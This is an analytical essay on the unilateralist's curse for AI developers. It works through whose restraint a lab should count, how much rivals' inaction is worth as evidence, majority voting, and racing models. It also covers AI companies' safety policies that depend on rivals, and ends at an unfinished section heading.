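# Whose restraint an AI developer should count when deciding whether to defer

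## The unilateralist's curse and the question of whom to count

The unilateralist's curse is a bias that arises when many well-meaning actors can each take the same step alone. They judge the step differently, and it happens if even one of them favours it. The most optimistic actor therefore decides for all of them, and bad steps go ahead more often than they should. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty nations that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the global temperature drops by almost a degree.

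A company that develops advanced AI can end up in the twentieth nation's position. It may want to take a specific step, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model, or publishing a model's weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy), and notice that others are holding back. The company defers if it holds back from a step it judges good because others judge it bad. Whether it ought to defer depends heavily on whose judgments it counts, and that group is its reference class. Rival companies, university researchers and the general public may well judge the same step differently.

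### How the curse works

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, lists five conditions for the curse: the actors share goals, each can take a given step whatever the others do, the step matters to those goals, each judges it independently and fallibly, and each acts on its own judgment. Suppose, as in the essay's example, that ten organisations are each right nine times in ten. If the step is bad, the chance that all ten see this is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%. Roughly two times in three, then, at least one of these quite reliable organisations misjudges the step and takes it.

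Bostrom and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which actors estimate how good or bad the step is. V* is the true value of the step, positive if it would serve the common good and negative if it would harm it. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

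Now suppose the step is bad. An actor holds back as long as its error is too small to push the estimate above zero, which happens with probability F(−V*). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is what remains:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* = −1 and errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, a single actor misjudges the step about 16% of the time. With four actors, each as careful as the single one, the chance that at least one acts is about 50% (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% there, but the value is 49.9%). The chance rises to 58% with five such actors and 82% with ten.

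The same errors do very little damage when the step is good. If V* = +1, the group misses out only if every actor is too pessimistic at once, which happens in about one in ten thousand cases with five actors. A bad step, however, needs only one mistaken optimist. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out this asymmetry in a footnote to *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, a working-paper version of the article.

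The model assumes that everyone wants what is best and that their errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so it does not require greed or recklessness. But the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to lie further above the truth, while the average of many independent estimates gets closer to it.

### Does it apply to AI developers?

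*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay applying older game theory on jury voting, objects that sensible actors would not behave like the ones in the model. An actor's choice to act matters only if nobody else acts. If the others act whenever they think the step is good, their inaction means they all judged it bad. Since they are as well informed as the actor, it has probably missed something. An actor who thinks this through will hold back more often than its own impression suggests, and Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher its threshold for acting should be. With such actors, the chance of error does not approach certainty as the group grows. The essay concedes that the group still makes many more mistakes than a majority vote would. The argument also works only if the others could have acted.

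People seem to reason this way only in part. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Everyone who could impose a risky event had the same goal but different information. Participants usually imposed it too often, because they acted when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this reduced the excess when only a few could act and they knew the stakes were high.

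That exception resembles frontier AI, where few companies can take the largest steps and most of them say the stakes are high. But it deserves limited weight, because the participants shared a goal, while AI developers have investors and rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a narrative in the United States that the country is already racing China to the most capable systems. Such competition gives an actor reasons to proceed that are unrelated to the common good, and these add to the effect of the curse. Two developers with identical beliefs about the risk could still choose differently because one of them is behind.

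Another objection is that the curse is real but mostly harmless. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often contain it. A researcher who finds a promising anti-malaria molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI combines all three. His view that AI would be under-regulated has held up fairly well in the United States, where, Rendall and colleagues report, the Trump administration has said it is determined to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers".

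*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs in most areas, and that people already understand the danger in the exceptions, such as weapons technology. It concludes that anyone who wants others to hold back should argue from specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many dissidents in history acted alone with good results, though they suspect that the successes are easier to remember than the failures.

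This is a fair warning against deferring automatically. It is less persuasive for advanced AI, because people disagree about how large the danger is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, while a majority put the chance lower. When informed people disagree that much, some of those able to act will be far more optimistic than the rest.

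### A majority vote, and who gets to vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity. An actor that is motivated by the common good and could take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so, by enough that the surplus of bad decisions would disappear if everyone did the same. One way to follow the principle is to promote a majority vote "among those capable of undertaking the initiative", accept the result, and encourage others to accept it. Where no vote is possible, an actor can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority in favour. An AI company can seldom poll its competitors before a release, so the imagined vote is its more realistic option.

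Voting helps a great deal in the model. With V* = −1 and the same errors as before, the results are:

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one acts alone | Chance that a majority favours the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 7 | 70% | 1.5% |

Both columns describe the same people with the same information. The improvement depends on the errors being independent, but real developers read the same papers and hire from the same places. It also depends on having settled who votes, which Bostrom and colleagues raise as a difficulty with their own proposal. Suppose three actors could take a step and two of them think it would be for the best, but almost all of the millions of other people it would affect think it would do more harm than good. A vote among the three would go two to one in favour, while a vote among everyone affected would go overwhelmingly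 against.

The same thing can happen with much less dramatic groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five AI companies could release a certain kind of model and they favour doing so by 3 to 2. Someone proposes adding twenty academics, nine of whom are in favour, which makes the total 12 to 13 against. Someone else objects that eight of the academics have never worked with large models. Seven of those eight were opposed, so removing them makes the count 11 to 6 for release. Each change might be defensible by itself, but a developer who makes such changes after seeing how people vote can get almost any answer it likes.

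Bostrom and colleagues list arguments for a larger voting group and for a smaller one. A larger group might include everyone competent enough to evaluate the step, or everyone it will affect. It might also include those who cannot act only because they earlier judged the step a bad idea and stopped developing the capacity. To argue for a smaller group, they describe five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Letting the fifth nation influence the others seems unfair when it will not accept the same limit on itself, and excluding it might give nations a reason to accept majority votes. An AI company that has already announced it will publish its weights whatever the vote's result is in much the same position as the fifth nation.

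In a footnote, the 2013 version also makes a practical argument against counting outsiders. Suppose the step is to publish a dangerous scientific finding that only a small group knows. Outsiders cannot judge it properly without knowing the finding, and telling them would amount to taking the step. The insiders could try to imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew, but that is hard for people who already have a view.

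Bostrom and colleagues say they cannot assess these arguments and leave them for further discussion. They add only that if the vote is limited to those able to act, the electorate is often easy to identify. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has called defining the reference class the hardest part of the problem. He seems right, because once the group is defined, the rest of the basic model is arithmetic.

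A developer can't avoid defining the group by holding back once a set number of people object, because what that number means depends on the group's size. Three objectors are a majority of five people, but if five thousand people each have a 16% chance of misjudging a good step, about eight hundred will object to it. A rule that any single objection is enough creates the reverse of the original curse, because the most pessimistic judge decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the curse too, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

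A larger group is sometimes less cautious. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with the clearance to read them presumably thought a leak would do harm, so a vote among those able to leak would have gone against him, but many outsiders might have voted for it. Someone who widens the group only when the new members are likely to object has the same problem as the developer who trims the list of academics.

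### The candidates in AI

Five groups come up repeatedly when people ask whose caution an AI developer should heed. Rival labs build systems of comparable capability and most closely resemble the actors in the original model. Academics study AI in universities, and most lack the computing power to build the largest systems. Safety organisations and outside evaluators examine models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. One of them is METR, which investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents; Rendall and colleagues cite that investigation. The other two groups are governments and the public, who will live with the results.

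These groups overlap, and a group's role can change. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A government that followed such advice would become a developer as well as a regulator.

A developer needs to ask whom to count for each particular step, because steps differ in how many actors could take them and how easily they can be undone. Very few organisations can afford the largest training runs, so the set of able actors, those who could take the step now or soon enough to affect its outcome, is small. Thousands of people, however, might be in a position to publish a technique for removing a model's safeguards. Publishing weights is hard to undo once copies have spread, while a company can usually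 withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is more severe for irreversible steps, though reversible ones still waste resources and may do their damage before anyone notices.

### Restraint and inability

Restraint means not taking a step one could take. If an actor lacks the means to take that step, its inaction shows only inability. Outsiders can easily confuse the two because in both cases a model stays unbuilt or unreleased.

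In the model, an actor's inaction is evidence about a step only if the actor could have taken it. An able actor holds back 84% of the time when the step is bad (V* = −1) and 16% of the time when it is good (V* = +1), so its inaction is a reason to think the step is bad. A university department with no means of training a frontier model always holds back, whether the step is good or bad, so its inaction is no evidence either way. A developer who sees that forty organisations have not taken a step, when only four of them could have, has at most four pieces of evidence.

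If an actor can't act, its inaction is uninformative, but its opinions may still have value. The same department may have published a careful argument that the training run would be dangerous, and that argument deserves attention on its merits.

Restraint can also mislead. A rival may have held back because the product would not have made money, or because nobody there thought of it. The definition covers these cases, since the rival could have acted, but its inaction is then weak evidence about the risk. The developer has to establish separately why the rival held back.

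### Evidence and authority

A developer might care what another actor thinks of a step because that actor's judgment may be accurate, or because the decision may be partly that actor's to make. Counting an actor as evidence means using its judgment as information about whether the step is good, as one would use a second medical opinion. Counting an actor as authority means giving it a say, whatever its expertise, because the step affects it or because it has a right to decide.

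How to read the case of the three actors and the millions depends on whether the millions count as evidence or as authority. If they count as evidence, it matters a great deal whether they know anything about the step that the three don't, and whether they reached their views separately. A million people repeating one commentator may add little to what the commentator said. If they count as authority, neither point weakens their claim, because people have a say over a risk to their lives even if they all learned about it from the same source.

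Authority can also change what a developer does without changing what it believes, whereas evidence should change the belief itself. Bostrom and colleagues have a slogan for this kind of deference: "comply in action, defy in thought." A company might remain convinced that a release would be good for the world and still hold back because a government entitled to decide has refused permission. An evaluator with no right to decide might change the company's mind by showing it a test result.

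The two grounds overlap somewhat. Bostrom and colleagues compare their proposal with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. On that account, a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following that person's directives than by using their own judgment. An authority's standing therefore depends partly on its accuracy. Still, the two grounds are open to different objections. If a developer shows that a regulator knows less about a model than it does, that weakens the case for treating the regulator's judgment as evidence. The developer would need a separate argument about whether the regulator has the right to forbid the release.

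## Listing the developers who could take the same step

The simplest way to choose a reference class is to count every actor who could take the step and nobody else. This list is fairly easy to draw up, because a developer can usually name the companies with enough chips and staff for a very large training run. Agreeing on who is competent to judge such a run could take months. The developer can also list the companies before it knows their views, which makes it harder to trim the list afterwards.

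Inaction is restraint only if the actor could have acted, so a list of able actors is also a list of those whose inaction might be evidence. An agreement among these actors can also prevent the step. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. It presumably helped that the group included most of the people who could have continued the research.

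Such a list can still miss someone. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. A list made a year earlier of who could reveal the mechanism would have included the four governments but not the magazine. The risk of missing someone is greatest when the step is to publish an idea, because that doesn't require a data centre.

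### Defining the step and the time horizon

The list depends on how the developer describes the step. Hundreds of organisations could arguably "build dangerous AI", so that description is too broad to be useful. Two decisions by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, involve much more specific steps. In November 2026, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research on future ones. A company needs a very large data centre to start a frontier pre-training run in November. To use a new frontier model for AI research in the model's first two weeks, a company must have just trained one, and very few have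 at any given moment.

A description can also be too narrow. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If the step is described as releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, the list contains only OpenAI, because no other developer could release that model. In the basic model of the curse, a step has the same value whoever takes it, so the description should state what the step would do to the world and leave out the product's name. For example, the step could be described as giving the public a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each stage, which any lab with a comparable model could do. OpenAI described its model Astra in roughly these terms in *Path to Astra*.

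However, the broader description makes OpenAI's decision weaker evidence. OpenAI's stated reason concerned its own model and standards, so another lab learns less from the decision than if OpenAI had judged the capability itself too dangerous for the public.

The developer also needs a time horizon, which is how soon another actor would have to act to make a difference. Suppose attackers might use a new model before software companies have fixed the flaws it can find, and the fixes will take six months. The list should then include a rival that could release something similar in three months, but not one that needs three years. The developer can then estimate when each possible actor could act.

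The list should include a rival that will be able to take the step in three months, because it might do so after the developer has declined. But the rival's inaction so far isn't evidence of restraint, since it couldn't have acted yet. The developer should therefore note beside each name whether that actor could already have taken the step.

### Matching a capability with open weights

The list is much longer if the step is matching a capability with open weights, which anyone can download, than if it is training the leading model. Few companies can compete for the lead at once, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

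*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists several ways a follower can catch up: independent development, theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, releases by competitors, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The number of developers on the leader's list therefore depends on how long after a capability first appears in a closed model it appears in one with open weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies trail the leader by two months and six open-weight developers trail it by eight. The leader has three rivals on its list if it looks six months ahead and nine if it looks a year ahead. It would also have nine at six months if the open-weight lag fell to four months.

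Commey treats the wait for an adequate substitute as random. If an actor obtains one at a rate of λ per year, its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The paper's baseline rate for well-resourced adversaries is 0.95, an illustrative value that gives an average wait of just over a year. If five open-weight developers independently caught up at that rate, each would have a 38% chance of matching the capability within six months, and the chance that at least one did so would be 91%.

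Real followers won't quite fit the formula. Its constant rate makes a developer as likely to catch up in the first week as in the fortieth, and labs that use the same published methods will tend to catch up together. A measured lag would be better, if it was measured for the right capability. Commey notes that a model can be an adequate substitute for another at finding software flaws but not at breaking into systems on its own. A lag measured on general tests could therefore put a company on the list for a step it can't yet take.

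A developer that publishes a model's weights also lets more people take later steps. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, and the smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory, which many personal computers have. Anyone with such a computer could try to remove the safeguards and pass on the result, and nobody could list all those people.

### How much a rival's inaction is worth

Once the developer has a list, it can work out how much each rival's inaction should change its own view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an able lab takes a step 70% of the time if the step is good and 30% of the time if it is bad. The lab then holds back 30% of the time when the step is good and 70% of the time when it is bad, so its inaction is evidence that the step is bad, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

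Often the developer won't know whether the lab could have acted. Let a be the probability that it could, and suppose this doesn't depend on whether the step is good. The lab takes a bad step with probability 0.3a and a good one with probability 0.7a, so the likelihood ratio for its inaction is:

(1 − 0.3a) / (1 − 0.7a)

| Probability that the lab could have acted | Inaction if the step is bad | Inaction if the step is good | Likelihood ratio |
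|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The evidence from a lab's restraint weakens faster than the probability that the lab could have taken the step. Ten labs that each had a 10% chance of being able to take it give a combined ratio of only 1.52, even if they judged independently, compared with 2.33 for a single lab that was certainly able. Before giving weight to the number of organisations that have held back, a developer should ask how many of them it is sure could have gone ahead.

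Suppose the developer begins 80% confident that the step is good, or odds of 4 to 1. If one able rival has held back, the odds fall to 4 / 2.33, or about 1.7 to 1, and the developer's confidence falls to 63%. If a second able rival has independently held back, it falls to 42%. If the developer goes ahead only when the step is more likely good than bad, two refusals are enough to reverse its decision.

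The probability a should also reflect how much time the rival has had to act. A lab that finished training a comparable model last week has barely had time to release it, so the developer can't yet treat its inaction as a decision. Commercial reasons for holding back weaken the evidence because they bring the 0.7 and the 0.3 closer together.

### Deciding before the rivals do

A developer often has to choose without seeing what its rivals will do. But its choice matters only if they all hold back, and their restraint would suggest that they judged the step less favourably. Game theorists call this pivotal reasoning.

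Bostrom and colleagues calculate the resulting threshold for a case where the true value of the step is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each actor's estimate adds an independent error with the same distribution. A lone actor should take the step if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

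An estimate of 0.54 is the break-even point. High estimates are partly luck, so under these assumptions an actor should expect the true value to be half of its estimate, or 0.27 here. But its choice matters only if the other actor's estimate fell below 0.54, and accounting for that lowers the expected value to zero.

To use this threshold exactly, an actor must know how many others there are, how values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that the others use the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually know all this. They find that an arbitrary rule, letting the tallest actor decide alone, does nearly as well. Most of the gain seems to come from not giving every actor a separate chance to make the same mistake.

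The jury-voting analysis of the curse builds on work by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) on juries that must be unanimous. In this analysis, each actor's impression of the step is either favourable or unfavourable. If pivotal reasoning persuaded every actor to hold back regardless of its own impression, the others' inaction would carry no information, and each actor should then trust its own impression.

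The argument's compromise is for an actor with a favourable impression to take the step only some of the time, at exactly the rate that makes the others' inaction cancel out its own impression. For five labs that are each right 70% of the time, that rate is 42% if the step is as likely to be good as bad and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. The table compares this with two other rules for the same five labs.

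| Rule | Chance that a bad step happens | Chance of missing a good step |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab acts on any favourable impression | 83% | 0.2% |
| Each lab acts on 42% of favourable impressions | 49% | 18% |
| The labs follow a majority vote | 16% | 16% |

The cautious labs take far fewer bad steps, but also fewer good ones. The majority vote is better than their rule on both counts because it uses all five impressions. Pivotal reasoning is therefore a fallback for labs that can't consult one another.

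Correcting for the curse also affects how a developer should interpret its rivals' inaction. If they already make this correction, their inaction is weaker evidence that the step is bad. A lab that acts on only 42% of its favourable impressions holds back 87% of the time when the step is bad and 71% of the time when it is good. The likelihood ratio for its inaction is therefore 1.24, compared with 2.33 for a lab that acts on every favourable impression.

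N, the number of actors in these calculations, includes only those able to take the step, because the extra caution comes from supposing that the others could have acted. If the only able developer also counted three university departments that can't train the model, it would set its threshold at 1 instead of 0 and give up good steps for no reason. If it left out three able rivals, it would set its threshold too low and could take bad steps.

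A developer also has to avoid counting the same rivals twice. The higher threshold makes up for not knowing what they decided. Once the developer has seen two able rivals decline and has lowered its confidence from 80% to 42%, also raising its threshold because of them would in effect count each refusal again. Applying the factor of 2.33 twice for each rival would lower its confidence to 12% on the same evidence. Rivals that haven't decided yet still count towards N.

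### Rivals who will go ahead regardless

Bostrom and colleagues cite fairness and incentives as grounds for excluding the fifth nation, which will go ahead with geoengineering whatever the vote's result. Those grounds concern who gets a say, and they give the other four nations no reason to think that the fifth nation's scientists are wrong about aerosols. If those scientists have run the best simulations, the other four should look at those simulations. Ignoring them as a punishment would make the four nations' own decision worse and do little harm to the fifth.

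A developer can treat a defecting rival in the same way, by giving it no vote but still using its judgment as evidence. The developer should ignore the rival's action, because a lab that will publish its weights whatever anyone finds acts with probability 1 whether the step is good or bad. The action therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does the inaction of a lab that can't act. The lab may have had good reasons for committing itself, and the developer can count those once.

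A rival that is certain to act can also change the value of the step. The developer should compare the world in which both act with the world in which only the rival does. Suppose a step does 10 units of net harm whoever takes it, and can only happen once, like the publication of a secret. If a rival has a 60% chance of taking the step anyway, the developer adds 4 units of expected harm by taking it. If the rival is certain to act, the developer adds none. The rival's likelihood of acting thus makes the developer's decision matter less, but it doesn't make a harmful step beneficial.

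When a rival will take a step anyway, a developer's own choice makes a difference only if it matters who acts or how many do. A developer with better safeguards might do some good by drawing users away from a careless rival, but a second actor can also add to the danger. If each of two training runs has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer that joins its rival raises the total risk from 5% to 9.75%, adding almost as much risk as it would by acting alone. A developer that hears "they will do it anyway" should therefore ask whether the step is more like publishing a secret, where a second release does little further harm, or starting a training run, where each one adds risk.

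### Company policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rivals' conduct into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Its third version took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 on 8 July. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its models' risk acceptable, whatever others did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

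An appendix to version 3.4 contains three commitments related to competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can.
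- If a competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

A "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

To apply the first two commitments, Anthropic has to list the developers who could take the same step and decide how soon counts as "soon". Under the second, a single competitor without a strong safety argument is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment, so that competitor has much the same effect as the fifth nation. The appendix also makes no promise in the case where one might most want it, when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does say that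 it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author takes significant responsibility for the 2026 update, points out that earlier versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The update also had a reason unrelated to competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold under the old policy could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it.

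OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm, has a clause that works in the opposite direction. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

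This clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the 2025 update when it announced that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's policy allows it to loosen its requirements after a rival has released something, which outsiders can usually check. Anthropic's promise to delay depends instead on a forecast of what its rivals will soon be able to do, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a commitment applies. A company that wanted to avoid delaying could overestimate its competitors, and few outsiders could show that it was wrong.

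Under both policies, a company considers whether holding back would still achieve anything, given what others do. It does not count a rival's restraint as evidence that a step is bad. The policies also make each company's conduct a weaker guide to its judgment. If OpenAI relaxed a requirement because a rival had released a model, a third lab should not treat the two releases as independent opinions that releasing is safe.

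### Models of racing and of withheld weights

Two models from 2026 describe what happens when actors expect their rivals to go ahead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize V. The system is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both states suffer a disaster of size D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

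Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With the invented values I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 20, a state would race for any prize above 1.25, though deploying is worthwhile only above 6.25. If D rises to 100, the state would still race for any prize above 1.25, though deploying is then worthwhile only above 26.25.

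The result depends on what the state expects to happen if it waits. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys, with the same chance of disaster. If both states could wait, D would matter again, because waiting would avoid the risk for the time being. Tan says explicitly that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The model shows how dangerous that assumption is, but not whether it is true of any particular rival.

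Tan then lets each state believe that it is the safer of the two. This adds a "saviour premium" to the value of deploying first, which equals D times the difference between the two safety probabilities. With D = 20, a state that puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 75% gets a premium of 1, which cancels the whole cost I, so it would race for a prize of any size.

This mechanism is mostly different from the unilateralist's curse, although Tan presents it as a formal version of the curse. In the curse, actors with the same goal make mistakes about whether a step is good, and they would do better by pooling their information. In Tan's basic model, both states judge the risk correctly and race because each wants the prize, so sharing their estimates would change nothing. Tan therefore proposes to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and to share the winner's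 prize. The saviour premium is closer to the curse. If both states claim it, at least one is wrong, because they can't both be safer than each other, and comparing evidence about their safeguards might help.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states choosing whether to race or pause on the way to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant work. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. If losing control would be harmful enough compared with the benefits of winning, both pause out of self-interest. Between these two cases, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other races to catch up.

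This model is a useful corrective to Tan because it treats rivals who will go ahead regardless as only one possibility. But it models a race, with payoffs for two states, and a company can't use it to find out whether its competitors have spotted a danger that it missed. In either model, a rival may proceed while believing that the step is dangerous. Its decision to go ahead is then weak evidence that the step is safe, so a developer that joins a race because others have joined should not also be reassured by how many have done so.

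In Commey's model of withheld weights, which involves neither racing nor mistaken judgments, a single planner compares ways of releasing an existing AI model. The question is whom withholding the weights would delay. Some attackers have the means to find a substitute, while others would misuse the AI model only if it were easy to get. Defenders could use it to protect software, but they may be slower to find a substitute than the best-resourced attackers.

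At one extreme, a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so withholding deprives defenders without reducing that state's capability. Even then, according to Commey, publishing is better only if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the harm from extra misuse by less capable attackers, exceed the discount rate times the one-time loss from an irreversible release. With Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35 and loss of 0.38, the net gain must exceed about 0.13 a year. If defenders and other users gain 0.4 a year, publishing is worthwhile when the extra misuse does 0.2 of harm a year, but not when it does 0.3.

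Commey found that keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That share was 8% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and 32% with wider ones. These figures are not probabilities, and they vary too much to rely on any one of them. For a developer tempted to publish because a rival already has the capability, the more useful result is that the best policy depends on people who aren't on its list of able actors, namely the defenders who lack the model and the would-be attackers who can't get one unless somebody publishes it.

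## Adding those who declined to build on grounds of risk

A list of actors able to take the step leaves out any organisation that could have acquired the means but chose not to because it judged the step too dangerous. A university department that could never afford the chips is also missing from the list, but its absence doesn't reflect a judgement about the risk. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote without the organisations that opted out might be skewed in favour of the step, since the remaining voters built the capacity because they liked the idea.

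Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty organisations have the money and talent to build a system that would let them take some step. Each forms an early view of the step, and each view has a 0.7 probability of being right, independently of the others. Those with a favourable view build the system. The rest drop the idea and stay opposed. By the time the step is possible, half of the builders have not reconsidered their early view. The other half have reassessed the step from scratch, and are again right with probability 0.7.

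If the step is bad, an average of six organisations misjudge it and build. Three of them keep their view, and an average of 0.9 of the other three make the same mistake again, so 3.9 are in favour. If the step is good, an average of fourteen build. Seven keep their view, and an average of 4.9 of the other seven confirm it, so 11.9 are in favour.

| | Step is bad | Step is good |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that build | 6 | 14 |
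| Share of builders in favour | 65% | 85% |
| Organisations that decline | 14 | 6 |
| Share of all twenty in favour | about 20% | about 60% |

On average, a majority of the builders votes "go" in both cases, so their vote gives no warning, while a majority of all twenty is right in both. A single vote could turn out differently. With six builders, a majority would favour the bad step about 65% of the time, and the vote would tie another 24% of the time.

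The problem is builders who never reconsider. If every builder reconsidered from scratch, only 30% would favour a bad step, and the majority would stop it. But on average, a majority will favour the bad step once more than two in seven builders keep their early view. That is a low threshold for companies that have spent years and a great deal of money acting on that view.

Adding the fourteen or six that declined also has a drawback, because they never reassess and so make the larger group somewhat too cautious. A good step fails to get a strict majority of the twenty about a quarter of the time, while a bad step almost never gets one.

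### Correcting for the selection

A developer can exclude the actors who declined to build and still interpret the builders' vote correctly, if it accounts for how they became builders. In the example, 65% of builders support a bad step and 85% support a good one, so any threshold between those figures separates the two on average.

A vote among builders is evidence that the step is good only if more than about 76% of them endorse it. Most builders favour the step whether it is good or bad, so an endorsement is only 1.31 times (0.85/0.65) as likely if the step is good as if it is bad. An objection is 2.33 times (0.35/0.15) as likely if the step is bad as if it is good. One objection therefore outweighs three endorsements. A vote of seven to three in favour is nearly twice as likely if the step is bad, even though the step would easily pass by majority rule.

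So leaving out those who declined biases a head count. A reader who corrects for the selection can avoid this bias but still has less information. With only the six builders voting, a bad step would pass a three-quarters threshold 32% of the time, which is half as often as under a simple majority but far more often than in a vote of all twenty.

The correction also requires a good estimate of how many builders have reconsidered. If 80% keep their early view instead of half, a bad step gets 86% support, well above the 76% threshold. A developer who adds the opted-out actors doesn't need this estimate to avoid bad steps, because a bad step then gets at most 30% support on average, however many builders keep their early view. The developer should add these actors where it can identify them, and otherwise require much more than a simple majority of the builders.

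### Who counts as having opted out

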